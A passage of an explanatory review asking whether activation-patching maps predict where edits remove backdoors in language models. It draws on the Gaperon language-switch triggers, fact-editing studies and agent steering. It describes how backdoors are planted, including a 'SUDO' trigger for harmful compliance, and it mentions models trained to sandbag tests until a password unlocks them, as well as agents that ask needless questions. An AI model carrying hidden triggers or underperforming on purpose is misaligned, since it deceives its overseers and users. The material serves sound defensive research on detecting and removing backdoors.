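# Whether causal localization predicts where editing removes a language-model backdoor

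## What do patching and editing each measure?

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. Ordinary testing can easily miss it because most inputs don't contain the trigger. Researchers who know the trigger can use activation patching to map where the backdoor is in the model. They run the model with and without the trigger, copy internal states from one run into the other, and see which copies transfer the planted behavior. Often they then try to remove the backdoor by changing the model, and the map seems like an obvious guide to where to make the change.

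Causal localization may not predict where editing removes a backdoor, because patching and editing measure different things. Patching measures how much copying one internal state from another run changes the model's output. An edit succeeds if the model stops misbehaving when the trigger is present and behaves as before when it is absent.

### A phrase that turns English into French

The Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models, contain harmless backdoors that their developers planted deliberately. According to *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), the models continue in French when "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" follows an English passage, and in German when "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" does. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) measured a 98.9% success rate for the French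 trigger in Gaperon-8B, the version with eight billion parameters.

A language switch suits this kind of research partly because nobody has to train a model to do something dangerous, and partly because it is easy to measure. Researchers can compare the probabilities that the next word will be French or English, while deciding whether a piece of code is malicious can be a matter of judgment.

Other backdoors are closer to what an attacker would want. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds by fine-tuning, or further training, a finished model on 1,000 examples, about a tenth of them poisoned. The phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model refuse every request, the word "SUDO" makes it comply with harmful requests, and a trigger sentence makes it label world news as sports. Such backdoors are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of triggered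 inputs on which the model gives the planted output.

### The parts of the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the three Latin words of the French trigger make nine. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In Gaperon-8B the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer adds to it twice. First come the attention heads, which bring in information from other positions earlier in the text. Then comes an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. With h(l) for the residual stream at some position after layer l,

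h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l),

and the attention term is itself the sum of what the separate heads write. Because every component (a head, an attention layer or an MLP) contributes by addition, a researcher can take out one component's share and put another in its place without disturbing what the others have already written.

After the final layer, the model turns the residual stream at the last position into a logit for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The effect of the Latin phrase has to reach that position before the model can switch to French.

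### Three runs and a percentage

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three passes through the same model. For the French backdoor, the three passes are as follows.

1. In the triggered run, the researcher feeds in an English passage followed by the Latin phrase and saves the internal states. The model leans towards French.
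2. In the corrupted run, the researcher keeps the passage but destroys the phrase, for instance by putting random noise or common English words in place of its tokens. The model leans towards English.
3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run with one change. At a single chosen place, the state from the triggered run overwrites the state that would have been there. The layers after that place compute as usual.

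Many papers use "clean" for one of the first two runs, but not always the same one. Kulumba and colleagues use it for the run with the trigger intact, while Yu and colleagues use it for inputs without a trigger. The terms "triggered" and "corrupted" avoid this ambiguity.

To say how far the patched run has moved, one needs a score. Kulumba and colleagues take the average logit of a set of French tokens and subtract the average logit of a set of English ones, so a positive score means French and a negative one English. They then express the effect of a patch as recovery, the share of the gap between corrupted and triggered output that one patched-in state restores:

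Recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (triggered score − corrupted score) × 100%

Suppose the triggered run scores 6 and the corrupted run scores −2, a gap of 8 points. If the patched run scores 4, the patch has recovered 6 of those 8 points, or 75%. These scores are invented but close to those measured in Gaperon-8B, where the median triggered score was 5.5 and the median corrupted score was −0.9 or −2.4, depending on how the researchers corrupted the trigger. That choice, like the choice of score, can change the localization map.

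Recovery has no fixed minimum or maximum. It is negative when a patched-in state pushes the output further towards English than it was in the corrupted run. The recoveries of separate components also need not add up to 100%, because later components react to what earlier ones write.

The researcher repeats the patched run for every place of interest, which can be as coarse as the whole residual stream at one layer and position or as fine as the output of one MLP or attention head. The researcher then ranks these places by patching effect. A localization is a claim, based on such a ranking, about which layers, positions or components carry the backdoor.

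However, high recovery means different things depending on whether one patches the whole residual stream or one component's contribution to it. The model computes its next-token logits solely from the residual stream at the last position after the final layer, so restoring that state gives 100% recovery in any model, for any backdoor. The same logic applies more loosely at earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a restored state already contains the effects of everything upstream that fed into it. High recovery from patching the residual stream at layer 20 therefore shows that the signal has arrived by layer 20. Testing whether layer 20 helps produce that signal requires patching only what that layer adds to the residual stream.

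### Enough, or needed?

So far the copying has gone one way, from the triggered run into the corrupted one. It tests whether a state is enough to bring the behavior back. Copying the other way, from the corrupted run into the triggered one, tests whether a state is needed to keep the behavior going. The literature calls the first direction denoising and the second noising. For the second, Kulumba and colleagues report mitigation:

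Mitigation = 100% − recovery,

where the patched score in the recovery formula now comes from a triggered run with one corrupted state in it. Keep the triggered score at 6 and the corrupted score at −2. If the corrupted state drags the triggered run down to 0, a quarter of the gap survives, and mitigation is 75%. If it drags the score down to −3, below the corrupted run itself, mitigation is 112.5%.

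The two directions need not agree. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why a component can restore the behavior when present even if removing it doesn't stop the behavior. In the circuit, two heads, A and B, both feed a later component C, and only C affects the output.

If C fires only when both heads, A and B, signal, restoring just one of them in a corrupted run does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. Corrupting either head in a triggered run shuts the behavior off, so both heads can be detected by corruption but not by restoration. The reverse is true if C fires when at least one head signals. Restoring either head then brings the behavior back, while corrupting only one changes nothing, because the other still activates C.

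Recovery measures the effect of adding something to a corrupted run, whereas removing a backdoor means taking something away from a triggered run. A head with zero recovery can therefore still be necessary for the backdoor, and removing a head with high recovery can make no difference. The second possibility is a particular concern for editing. Much of the work on mapping backdoors nonetheless relies on adding outputs. Yu and colleagues rank heads by putting each head's average triggered output into runs without the trigger. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) put head outputs from runs with the real Latin phrase into runs with a fake one of the same length. Both groups then ablate the top-ranked heads as a separate check, which is sound practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise treats evidence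 for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behavior and ablation destroys it.

### Ways of editing out a backdoor

An edit is any change to the model meant to remove the backdoor. Run-time edits alter activations while the model runs and leave its parameters unchanged, so they protect only the copies that run with the code that makes the edits. Weight edits change the parameters, so any copy of the edited model file includes them. People have tried four main editing methods on backdoors.

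- Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting it with zero, with its average over some dataset, or with its value from a corrupted run. Yu and colleagues set the outputs of their top-ranked heads to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda think the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.
- Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, or subtracts one, while the model runs. Yu and colleagues add up the average triggered outputs of their 32 top-ranked heads and subtract the sum at the last position of one layer.
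- Replacing a module swaps an MLP or attention layer for something simpler. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, find the few directions along which a module's output varies most and build a small matrix from them. Each direction has an adjustable strength, so the replacement can turn the backdoor up or down.
- Changing weights alters the parameters themselves, by a direct calculation or by further training. The calculation can be quite short, as shown below. For the training route, *Patcher* (2026) first finds the trigger and then trains the model to refuse harmful prompts with and without it, while holding its answers to benign prompts steady. ("Patching" in that paper means repair and has nothing to do with copying activations.)

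The direct calculation comes from Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. They average the model's activations over responses to triggered prompts, do the same for ordinary prompts, and take the difference between the averages. After some cleaning and rescaling this gives a direction b of length 1 that stands for the backdoor. Let W be a matrix through which a layer writes into the residual stream. In its simplest form the edit is

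W′ = W − b bᵀ W,

after which bᵀW′ = 0, and the layer can no longer write anything along b. Kim and colleagues found this version too blunt. The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions their models use to refuse harmful requests, so deleting it weakens refusal as well, and their full method adds terms that hold refusal in place.

Ablation and steering also work on a finer unit than the head. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to split an activation into many directions, or features, of which only a few are active at a time. Antoun and colleagues set selected features to zero and rebuild the activation from the rest, or add a feature's direction to activations on prompts without a trigger to see whether the model responds in French. They also point out that a feature that is active on triggered prompts may help an auditor detect the backdoor but be no use for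 removing it, because removal requires a feature that lies on the causal path and this one may not.

Localization and editing can closely resemble each other, as in the related case of sandbagging. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) deals with models trained to underperform on tests, where text in the prompt, such as a password, switches them between the underperforming and honest conditions. The edit overwrites one axis of the residual stream with its value from the honest condition, at a layer chosen from the causal model, and leaves the weights unchanged.

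### When has an edit worked?

Putting a corrupted state into a triggered run is already a run-time edit, a form of ablation, so mitigation is a measurement of editing. But it is a narrow one that leaves much about editing untested. It measures only the shift in logits for one next token, on triggered prompts, when the researcher has a corrupted version of each prompt to take a state from.

Kim and colleagues set a stricter standard for editing. Given an ordinary prompt x and the same prompt with the trigger inserted, τ(x), the edited model should answer τ(x) as the backdoored model answered x, and its answer to x should not change. The first requirement applies to whole answers. The second concerns collateral damage, the loss of normal ability that an edit causes, which a score taken only on triggered prompts cannot measure.

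Attack success rate covers only part of the first demand. A LessWrong replication of Yu and colleagues' work, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, studied a backdoor that answers every triggered request with "I am sorry. I can not help with that". Some edited models still refused but switched to "We are sorry". Those answers counted as cured under attack success rate because the planted sentence was gone. "Edit success" can thus mean anything from a smaller logit difference to a model that is useful again, and whether a localization map predicts it may depend on which of these a study measured.

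### Three versions of the expectation

The idea that localization should guide editing predates the work on backdoors. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a study of facts stored in language models, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) call it a reasonable assumption that one should first find the component responsible for a behavior and then edit it. They also note that researchers often check a localization by editing the identified place and seeing whether the behavior changes. This check does not show whether editing another place would work as well or better, or whether edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localization. Their distinctions suggest three versions of the expectation for backdoors.

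The claim that causal localization predicts where editing removes a backdoor has three versions. The weakest is that an edit at the place with the largest patching effect removes the backdoor. A stronger version is that no other place gives a better result than this one with the same kind of edit. The strongest is that edits work better at places with larger patching effects.

The versions can give different results. In the invented figures below, the patching effect at each of four places is the same in every case. Each case shows the share of triggered prompts for which an edit at each place would stop the backdoor behavior.

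| | Place A | Place B | Place C | Place D | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 70% | 40% | 20% | 5% | |
| Edit success, case 1 | 90% | 96% | 94% | 91% | The top place works |
| Edit success, case 2 | 90% | 30% | 40% | 60% | The top place works and is best |
| Edit success, case 3 | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% | All three versions |
| Edit success, case 4 | 20% | 15% | 8% | 2% | The top place is best and success tracks the map, but no edit works |

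In Case 1, editing place A removes the backdoor, but editing a place picked at random would have worked just as well. Someone who edits only place A could wrongly take the success as evidence for the localization. To rule this out, a study has to edit other places too. In Case 4, the map ranks the places perfectly, but no edit removes the backdoor.

Patching could reduce the number of edits someone has to try when removing a backdoor. If editing the top-ranked location reliably works, they need only one patching map and one edit. Patching takes less work than testing edits. Yu and colleagues score heads by the probability of the planted output because that takes a single pass through the model, whereas attack success rate takes one pass for every token the model generates. A candidate edit also needs tests on ordinary prompts, and some edits need training first.

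It matters whether the highest-ranked location is the best place to edit, because edits can cause different amounts of collateral damage. For example, two edits may both disable the trigger while only one degrades the model's French. Someone who stops at the first location that works won't know whether another would have caused less damage, unless the localization map reliably ranks the less damaging location higher.

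The strongest version of the claim, that editing success follows the whole causal ranking, matters when the top-ranked location is unsuitable for editing. Lasnier and colleagues found that the heads that carry the language trigger overlap with the heads that handle ordinary French and German, so editing the top-ranked location may also damage the model's ordinary use of those languages. If editing success follows the ranking, it makes sense to try the next location and skip those near the bottom. Otherwise, the ranking is no guide below first place, and researchers would have to try edits everywhere.

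This last version is also the easiest to quantify. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does so for stored facts, in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right as most language models do. It ranks groups of layers by patching effect and by how well edits work there, then computes the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.98 in a model called LLaDA and 0.33 in another called Dream. In Dream, the patching effect dropped after the early-to-middle layers, while edits kept working across a much broader range of layers. This pattern is closer to case 1 than to case 3.

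## What did tests on facts, truthfulness and agent decisions find?

Most of the evidence against using localization to choose where to edit comes from behaviors other than backdoors. Researchers have compared localization results with the effects of edits for stored facts, truthful answering and an agent's choice between asking a question and acting. These comparisons don't settle whether localization predicts where editing removes a backdoor, but they show how such predictions can fail and which controls reveal the failure.

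### Facts in GPT-J

ROME, a well-known method for changing a fact in a language model, is based on the assumption that causal localization shows where to edit. Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to find that early-to-middle MLP layers mattered most, on average, when a model recalled a fact, so they made their edits there. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers and six billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default. It makes a small change to one MLP matrix so that the model completes a prompt with a false answer chosen by the researcher, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

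ROME works well, and Hase and colleagues asked whether the map helped explain why. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's tokens (here, the university's name) and measured recovery when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers at a time, which produced a separate map for each fact. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

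Hase and colleagues found that facts with a larger patching effect at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite at that layer (correlation −0.13). They should have been easier to rewrite if edits work best where the model stores a fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the fact's patching effect at that layer raised this to 94.8%. The patching effect alone explained 1.6%.

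ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so nearly all the edits succeeded and there was little variation for any localization map to predict. Much of the variation explained by the edit layer presumably comes from the failure at layer 28. The result is consistent with the weakest version of the expectation, that an edit at the top-ranked layer usually works, but it counts against the idea that editing works better there than at other layers.

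Perhaps the edit was simply a bad match for the map. Patching restores a true answer, while ROME installs a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other edits:

- pushing the model towards whatever it had answered when the subject was noisy;
- erasing the fact, by lowering the probability of the true answer;
- strengthening the fact, by raising that probability;
- forcing the model to give the true answer even when the subject is noisy.

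They ran each one with ROME, MEMIT (a relative of ROME that spreads the change over several layers) and two forms of fine-tuning. The patching effect added at most 3.2 percentage points to what the edit layer already explained. That maximum came from forcing the true answer on a noisy prompt, which most closely resembles the patching experiment but has little practical use. Removing a backdoor is more like erasing a fact, where the patching effect added at most 0.3 points.

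Hase and colleagues ran two further checks that bear on backdoors. First, they looked at the 74 facts whose patching effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case most facts are spread so thinly over the layers that any edit hits part of them. For these facts, the map still added only 0.2 points for ROME. Second, they made maps by setting MLP outputs to zero in an ordinary run, because restoring states might be the wrong test, as it doesn't show what a behavior needs. The correlations with edit success were again near zero.

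They conclude that finding which internal states carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, as patching does, is a different question from finding where an edit would best change the answer. The two locations could differ because a model builds up information over many layers, and an edit at one layer may override what five or ten others have contributed. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They offer this as a hypothesis and see a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, so where information enters the residual stream ought to matter.

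### Truthfulness and the random heads

ROME is strong enough to work almost anywhere in a model. A weaker edit can make a localized site look special when it isn't. Wang and Veitch (2025) found a clear example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

Wang and Veitch began by repeating an earlier experiment that had traced truthfulness to 16 of those heads. The earlier method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, and selects the heads with the most accurate probes rather than using patching. It then steers those heads by adding the difference between their average outputs on truthful and untruthful answers. Wang and Veitch compared this with the same steering at 16 random sets of 16 heads. They scored the model's answers for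 truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two, so that truthful but uninformative answers would score poorly. Steering the localized heads scored clearly higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect.

The random heads may have done badly only because they received bad edits, which would weaken the evidence that truthfulness resides in the 16 heads. The steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe is also likely to give a noisy steering vector. To test this, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit that each set of heads allowed.

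They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix alone and trains a small addition to it. In an attention layer, the outputs of all the heads form one long vector o, and the layer writes Wo into the residual stream. The smallest possible LoRA addition is b aᵀ, the product of two trained vectors, with which the layer writes

Wo + (aᵀo) b.

The number aᵀo sets the strength of the edit for the current input, and b is the direction it adds. In this form b doesn't belong to any particular head. Wang and Veitch therefore put Wb in its place:

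Wo + (aᵀo) Wb = Wo + (aᵀo) Σₕ Wₕbₕ.

Here Wₕ is the part of W that handles head h, and bₕ is the matching part of b. Setting bₕ to zero for every head outside the chosen set means the edit writes only to that set, though its strength aᵀo can still depend on every head in the layer. Training then adjusts a and b on pairs of answers to the same question to raise the truthful answer's probability relative to the untruthful one's, up to a fixed margin.

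With these optimized edits, the 16 localized heads did about as well as training with no restriction on heads. But random heads often did just as well, even though simple steering at those same heads had had little effect. Editing fewer heads didn't support the localization either. Wang and Veitch tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five matched the unrestricted training. None of the five had a high probe accuracy.

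This weakens the common argument that if an edit at some place changes a behavior, the behavior must reside there. Training can create a new way of producing the behavior at a head that previously had no part in it, since later layers respond to whatever that head writes into the residual stream. A successful edit therefore shows that one can control the behavior from that head, but not that the model was using the head before. This may not matter to someone who only wants to remove a backdoor, since any of several sites would do, but the edit's success is then no evidence that the localization was correct. Backdoor studies can check for this by optimizing the same kind of edit at random sites.

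Wang and Veitch tested a map made with probes, so their result is weaker evidence about maps made by patching. They also found that the localized heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers, but lost it in the text the model wrote. The usual patching score for the French backdoor is closer to a multiple-choice score because it compares the logits of fixed sets of tokens. A map could therefore predict how an edit changes that score but not what the edited model writes.

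### Facts with a known location

The localization maps in these studies may have been wrong, and an accurate map might have predicted the results of the edits. This is hard to rule out when nobody knows where the model really stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for localization methods, points out that comparing one method with another shows only whether the two agree.

The same problem affects unlearning, making a model forget particular training data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which updating randomly chosen regions of a model removed knowledge just as effectively as updating localized regions. Again, the localized regions might have been the wrong ones.

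In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) injected made-up facts into Qwen2.5-7B through parameters they had chosen, so they knew which parameters held each fact. Their localization score identified those parameters with a result of 0.981, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They then unlearned 36 facts in two ways, by updating the model's original weights or by updating a LoRA addition. For only 17 of the 36 facts, about what chance would give, the better place to intervene was the place where they had injected the fact.

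The reason is that the LoRA update won 35 times out of 36, almost regardless of where the fact was. The test is coarse, with only two options, and can't show how a detailed map of layers would have done. But it does show that an accurate localization can be useless for choosing an edit. Backdoors resemble these facts in that someone planted them, and in experiments the researchers know which parameters they trained.

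### Diffusion models

For stored facts, how well the map and the edit agree also depends on the model, as the contrast between LLaDA and Dream shows. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which reports that result, uses a method that suits the backdoor question better than the GPT-J test in one respect. Hase and colleagues gave each fact its own map and its own edit, whereas a single backdoor edit has to work on every triggered prompt, so layers should be compared by their average effects. The diffusion study did this by moving a four-layer window through the model, editing 500 facts at once at each step, and comparing the success rates with patching effects averaged over a separate set of facts.

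A faulty map doesn't seem to explain the low correlation in Dream, because two other methods ranked its layers almost the same way. One uses gradients and the other sets MLP outputs to zero, and both rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the one from patching. The map was also of some use for editing, since the best window for editing Dream, layers 4 to 7, was in the early-to-middle part of the model where patching effects were large. The patching and editing results disagreed on layers further down the ranking.

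In a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, patching had its largest effect at the subject's first token, but editing worked better at the subject's last token. Edits succeeded on 62% of facts at the first token and 91% at the last. In two other models that the researchers added as a check, the last subject token was best for both patching and editing. For their main experiments, the researchers chose the edit layers by trying out different ones.

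### Agents that ask too often

Removing a backdoor means changing a model's behavior under one condition without changing it elsewhere. The closest precedent is *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), which studies agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user tells the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. A good edit has to stop such questions but keep the ones the agent asks when a request is ambiguous.

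The researchers needed models that sometimes acted on clear requests and sometimes asked needless questions instead, and found five suitable families among thirteen candidates. At each layer, they trained a probe on the last position to predict whether the model would ask or act. To test whether the probe's direction affected that decision, they moved the residual stream along it, past its usual value in runs where the model acted. At the best layer, which they chose on separate examples, this turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions.

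Random directions changed almost nothing, but the researchers ran that control only at a milder strength. At that strength, the probe's direction changed 12% to 20% of decisions in four model families and 75% in the fifth, Phi-4.

The causal test was important because probes alone would have been a poor guide. The researchers could also read from the residual stream whether the model represented the request as ambiguous, but pushing that representation strongly towards "unambiguous" stopped at most one of 74 needless questions in Qwen2.5-3B and none of 76 in gemma-2-2b.

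A run-time edit at the localized site worked in all five families, but weight edits were much less reliable. Zavattari and colleagues trained two LoRA edits on the same corrected examples with the same settings. One could change only a band of layers around the causal site, such as 8 of the 36 layers in Qwen2.5-3B, while the other could change every layer. To pass, an edit had to halve both the interventions and the total workload of a simulated supervisor. The edited model could lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

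| Model | Needless questions stopped by steering | Runs passed, causal band only | Runs passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Steering success does not predict which models can be edited successfully at the same site. Steering worked almost equally well in Qwen and Mistral-Nemo, but the band edit passed every time in one and failed every time in the other. Most of the failures involved collateral damage. After the band edit, gemma never asked a question, even on 100 ambiguous requests, so the edit would have scored perfectly on a test with only clear requests.

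The width of the band may matter as much as its location. When the researchers edited 3 layers of gemma, the model couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 or 12 layers, it learned never to ask, even about ambiguous requests. Only with 18 of the 26 layers did it learn to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones. The study never tried an equally wide band elsewhere, so it can't separate the effect of width from that of location. The failures therefore don't show that the causal site was a bad place to edit, and the success in Qwen doesn't show that it was better than another eight-layer band.

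Zavattari and colleagues also tried to predict in which models a band edit would pass, and recorded their predictions before seeing the results. Their first rule used the angle between the ask-or-act direction and a direction for the style of the reply. The two were nearly at right angles in Qwen, where the band edit passed, and much closer together in gemma, where it failed. OLMo-3 had the most clearly separated directions, so the rule predicted a pass, but the edit failed. They then wrote down a second rule that took account of the depth of the causal site. The two rules made opposite predictions for Phi-4, and the first run there contradicted both. They had agreed in advance on when to stop, and did not fit a third rule.

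### Predicting an edit from a weaker one

Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, had more success by testing a weak version of the edit itself. They steered Qwen3-1.7B-Base at several strengths on 3,000 items from question-answering and reasoning datasets. Clean steering, which shifts the target answer without harming related knowledge or general ability, was rare. At one layer, the best kind of direction gave a clean result at some strength in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions.

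Measures of localization, such as how well a direction separated right statements from wrong ones, barely predicted which cases would be clean. The best predictor was the model's response to a weak push, at a strength of 0.1. Across three models, using that response to forecast the results at 0.25 and 0.5 scored between 0.80 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The localization measures didn't include patching effects, so a patching map might have done better. Testing the edit at low strength is still a useful baseline for judging any map, because it requires no theory of where the behavior is.

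## Where does patching place a language-switching backdoor?

None of those comparisons involved a backdoor. The most detailed patching maps of a backdoor come from two studies of the Gaperon models, in which largely the same researchers traced the same Latin trigger phrase by different methods. Both studies found that the trigger's representation forms in the early layers, but they give different lists of the components that matter later.

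### The Gaperon triggers

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, released models of three sizes with their training data and code. They planted the triggers during pretraining, the long first stage of training, on general text. Each poisoned sample starts in English and switches to French or German after the Latin phrase. In one sample that Lasnier and colleagues print, a sentence about coffee machines breaks off after "brew", and the text resumes after the trigger with the German for "hot drinks".

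Training included 25,600 such samples for each language, each used only once. For the 8B model, about one in four million training tokens was a trigger token. Godey and colleagues then tested the triggers on 1,000 English documents that were not in the training data.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1B (also called 1.5B) | 16 | 512 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
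| Gaperon-8B | 32 | 1,024 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon-24B | 40 | 1,280 | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Some planted triggers work less well. The training data of Apertus, another open model family, contained 50 conversations, each repeated twice, with a trigger meant to make the model reply in German. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues couldn't get the released models to respond to the trigger reliably.

A harmless language switch is easy to measure, and it can also be easier to map than harmful behavior. Kulumba and colleagues point out that training a model to misbehave on a trigger can also make it behave worse without the trigger. It would then be harder to tell which changes belong to the backdoor.

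The French trigger also switches on a behavior that the models were trained on extensively. French made up 24% to 39% of the training text, depending on the stage, while German made up less than 1%.

### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier and colleagues mapped the backdoor in two ways. They first copied the residual stream from runs with the real trigger phrase into runs with a fake one, at one layer and one token position at a time. The trigger information formed at the phrase's last token, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. In the 8B model this happened by about layer 4, and in the 24B model within the first four to seven of its 40 layers. The exception was the German trigger in the 1B model, whose signal appeared first at an earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12 of 16.

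For the second map, Lasnier and colleagues ranked attention heads. They replaced one head's output in the fake-phrase runs with its average output in the real-phrase runs, and measured how much more likely this made a continuation in the target language. Only a few heads had a large effect. In the 8B model, most of them were in the upper third of the layers, far above the point where the trigger representation forms. Head 26 in layer 17 and head 17 in layer 27 ranked high for both triggers.

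The researchers then looked for heads that carry the output language without a trigger. They copied head outputs from runs with French context into runs with English context, again scoring a French continuation, and did the same for German, Italian and Spanish. Much the same late heads stood out for all four languages, although the model had no planted Italian or Spanish trigger. Other multilingual models have such heads too. *Focusing on Language* (2025) reports that switching off the 2% of heads most important to a language harms a model's text prediction more than switching off random heads does.

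To compare the trigger heads with the language heads, Lasnier and colleagues took the top ten of each and computed the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two sets of ten heads with x in common is x / (20 − x). The index for a trigger and its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, and the chance of sharing three or more is below one in a thousand in any of the models. The French and German triggers also shared three of their ten heads with each other in the 1B model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B.

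Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers hijack the models' language circuits. Antoun and colleagues explain that "hijack" here means the trigger redirects the model's existing language machinery instead of running through a separate backdoor module.

Another test supports this reading, though less strongly for the French trigger than for the German one. For the head with the most overlap in each model, the researchers compared its average output after the trigger with its average output in ordinary text of the same language. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most values were between 0.37 and 0.80, while outputs for French and German were nearly unrelated to each other. But the French trigger scored only 0.37 in the 8B model and 0.13 in the 1B model.

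The overlap is also partly due to how the researchers measured it. Both rankings score heads by how much they raise the probability of text in the target language, so a head that helps the model write French will rank high in both, however the model recognized the Latin phrase. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the backdoor uses ordinary language heads in its later stages, but it provides little evidence about how the first few layers recognize the trigger. Four to seven of the top ten trigger heads were missing from the language list. Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the cutoff of ten from earlier results, and that the index ignores the size of each head's effect.

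### How nine tokens reach one position

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. They used 100 English prompts ending with the trigger phrase, so the phrase's ninth token was also the last position in the prompt. For the corrupted runs, they substituted noise for the phrase's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input.

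They first restored the residual stream at only the last position, one layer at a time. Recovery rose along an S-shaped curve and was steepest around layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine trigger positions necessarily gave about 100% recovery from the first layer, because it undoes the corruption. The researchers conclude that the signal moves from the other trigger tokens into the last position between layers 3 and 7, which roughly agrees with the earlier study.

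Only attention heads can do this, but no single head contributes much. Among the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, patching the strongest one recovered about 3%, and patching the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. No single early head is therefore an obvious candidate for removal to disable the trigger.

These heads depend on the order of the tokens. Shuffling the nine tokens reduced every head's effect to around zero, and the model preferred French on 12% of prompts instead of 98%. Moving whole words around usually made little difference. The trigger still worked more than 96% of the time in four of the five possible rearrangements, but only 69.8% of the time when the word order was completely reversed.

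Kulumba and colleagues suggest that early heads assemble each Latin word from its three tokens, then add the words together at the last position, where their order wouldn't change the sum. This explains the four harmless rearrangements but not the reversal, which they think may put the words in positions that later heads can't handle. They haven't shown that particular heads process particular words.

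### A signal that language probes miss

Between layers 8 and 30, almost no component seems to add to the signal. Restoring the output of a single MLP in layers 5 to 30 lowered the French score by 5% to 20% of the gap. The researchers attribute this drop to the mismatch between the one restored output and the corrupted state around it, not to those MLPs suppressing French.

Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, to see how the signal is represented as it passes through the model. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to 26, and switched to French only at the end. But corrupting the last position at any of the layers classified as English stopped the model from switching to French, which shows that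 the signal was still present there.

The researchers interpret this as a "latent detour", in which the signal travels at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. Their own check doesn't confirm this geometry. They computed the French-English direction from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and it was consistent across pairs only in layers 0 to 5. For layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden, they write that there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to".

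The result shows only that the triggered state doesn't resemble ordinary French closely enough for a probe trained on ordinary French to recognize it. Each probe was trained on 30 sentence pairs in a 4,096-dimensional space, so many boundaries would have fit its training data equally well. A classifier trained on triggered prompts might do much better, and Antoun and colleagues found SAE features at layer 15 that identify such prompts almost perfectly.

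### The last MLP and layer 17

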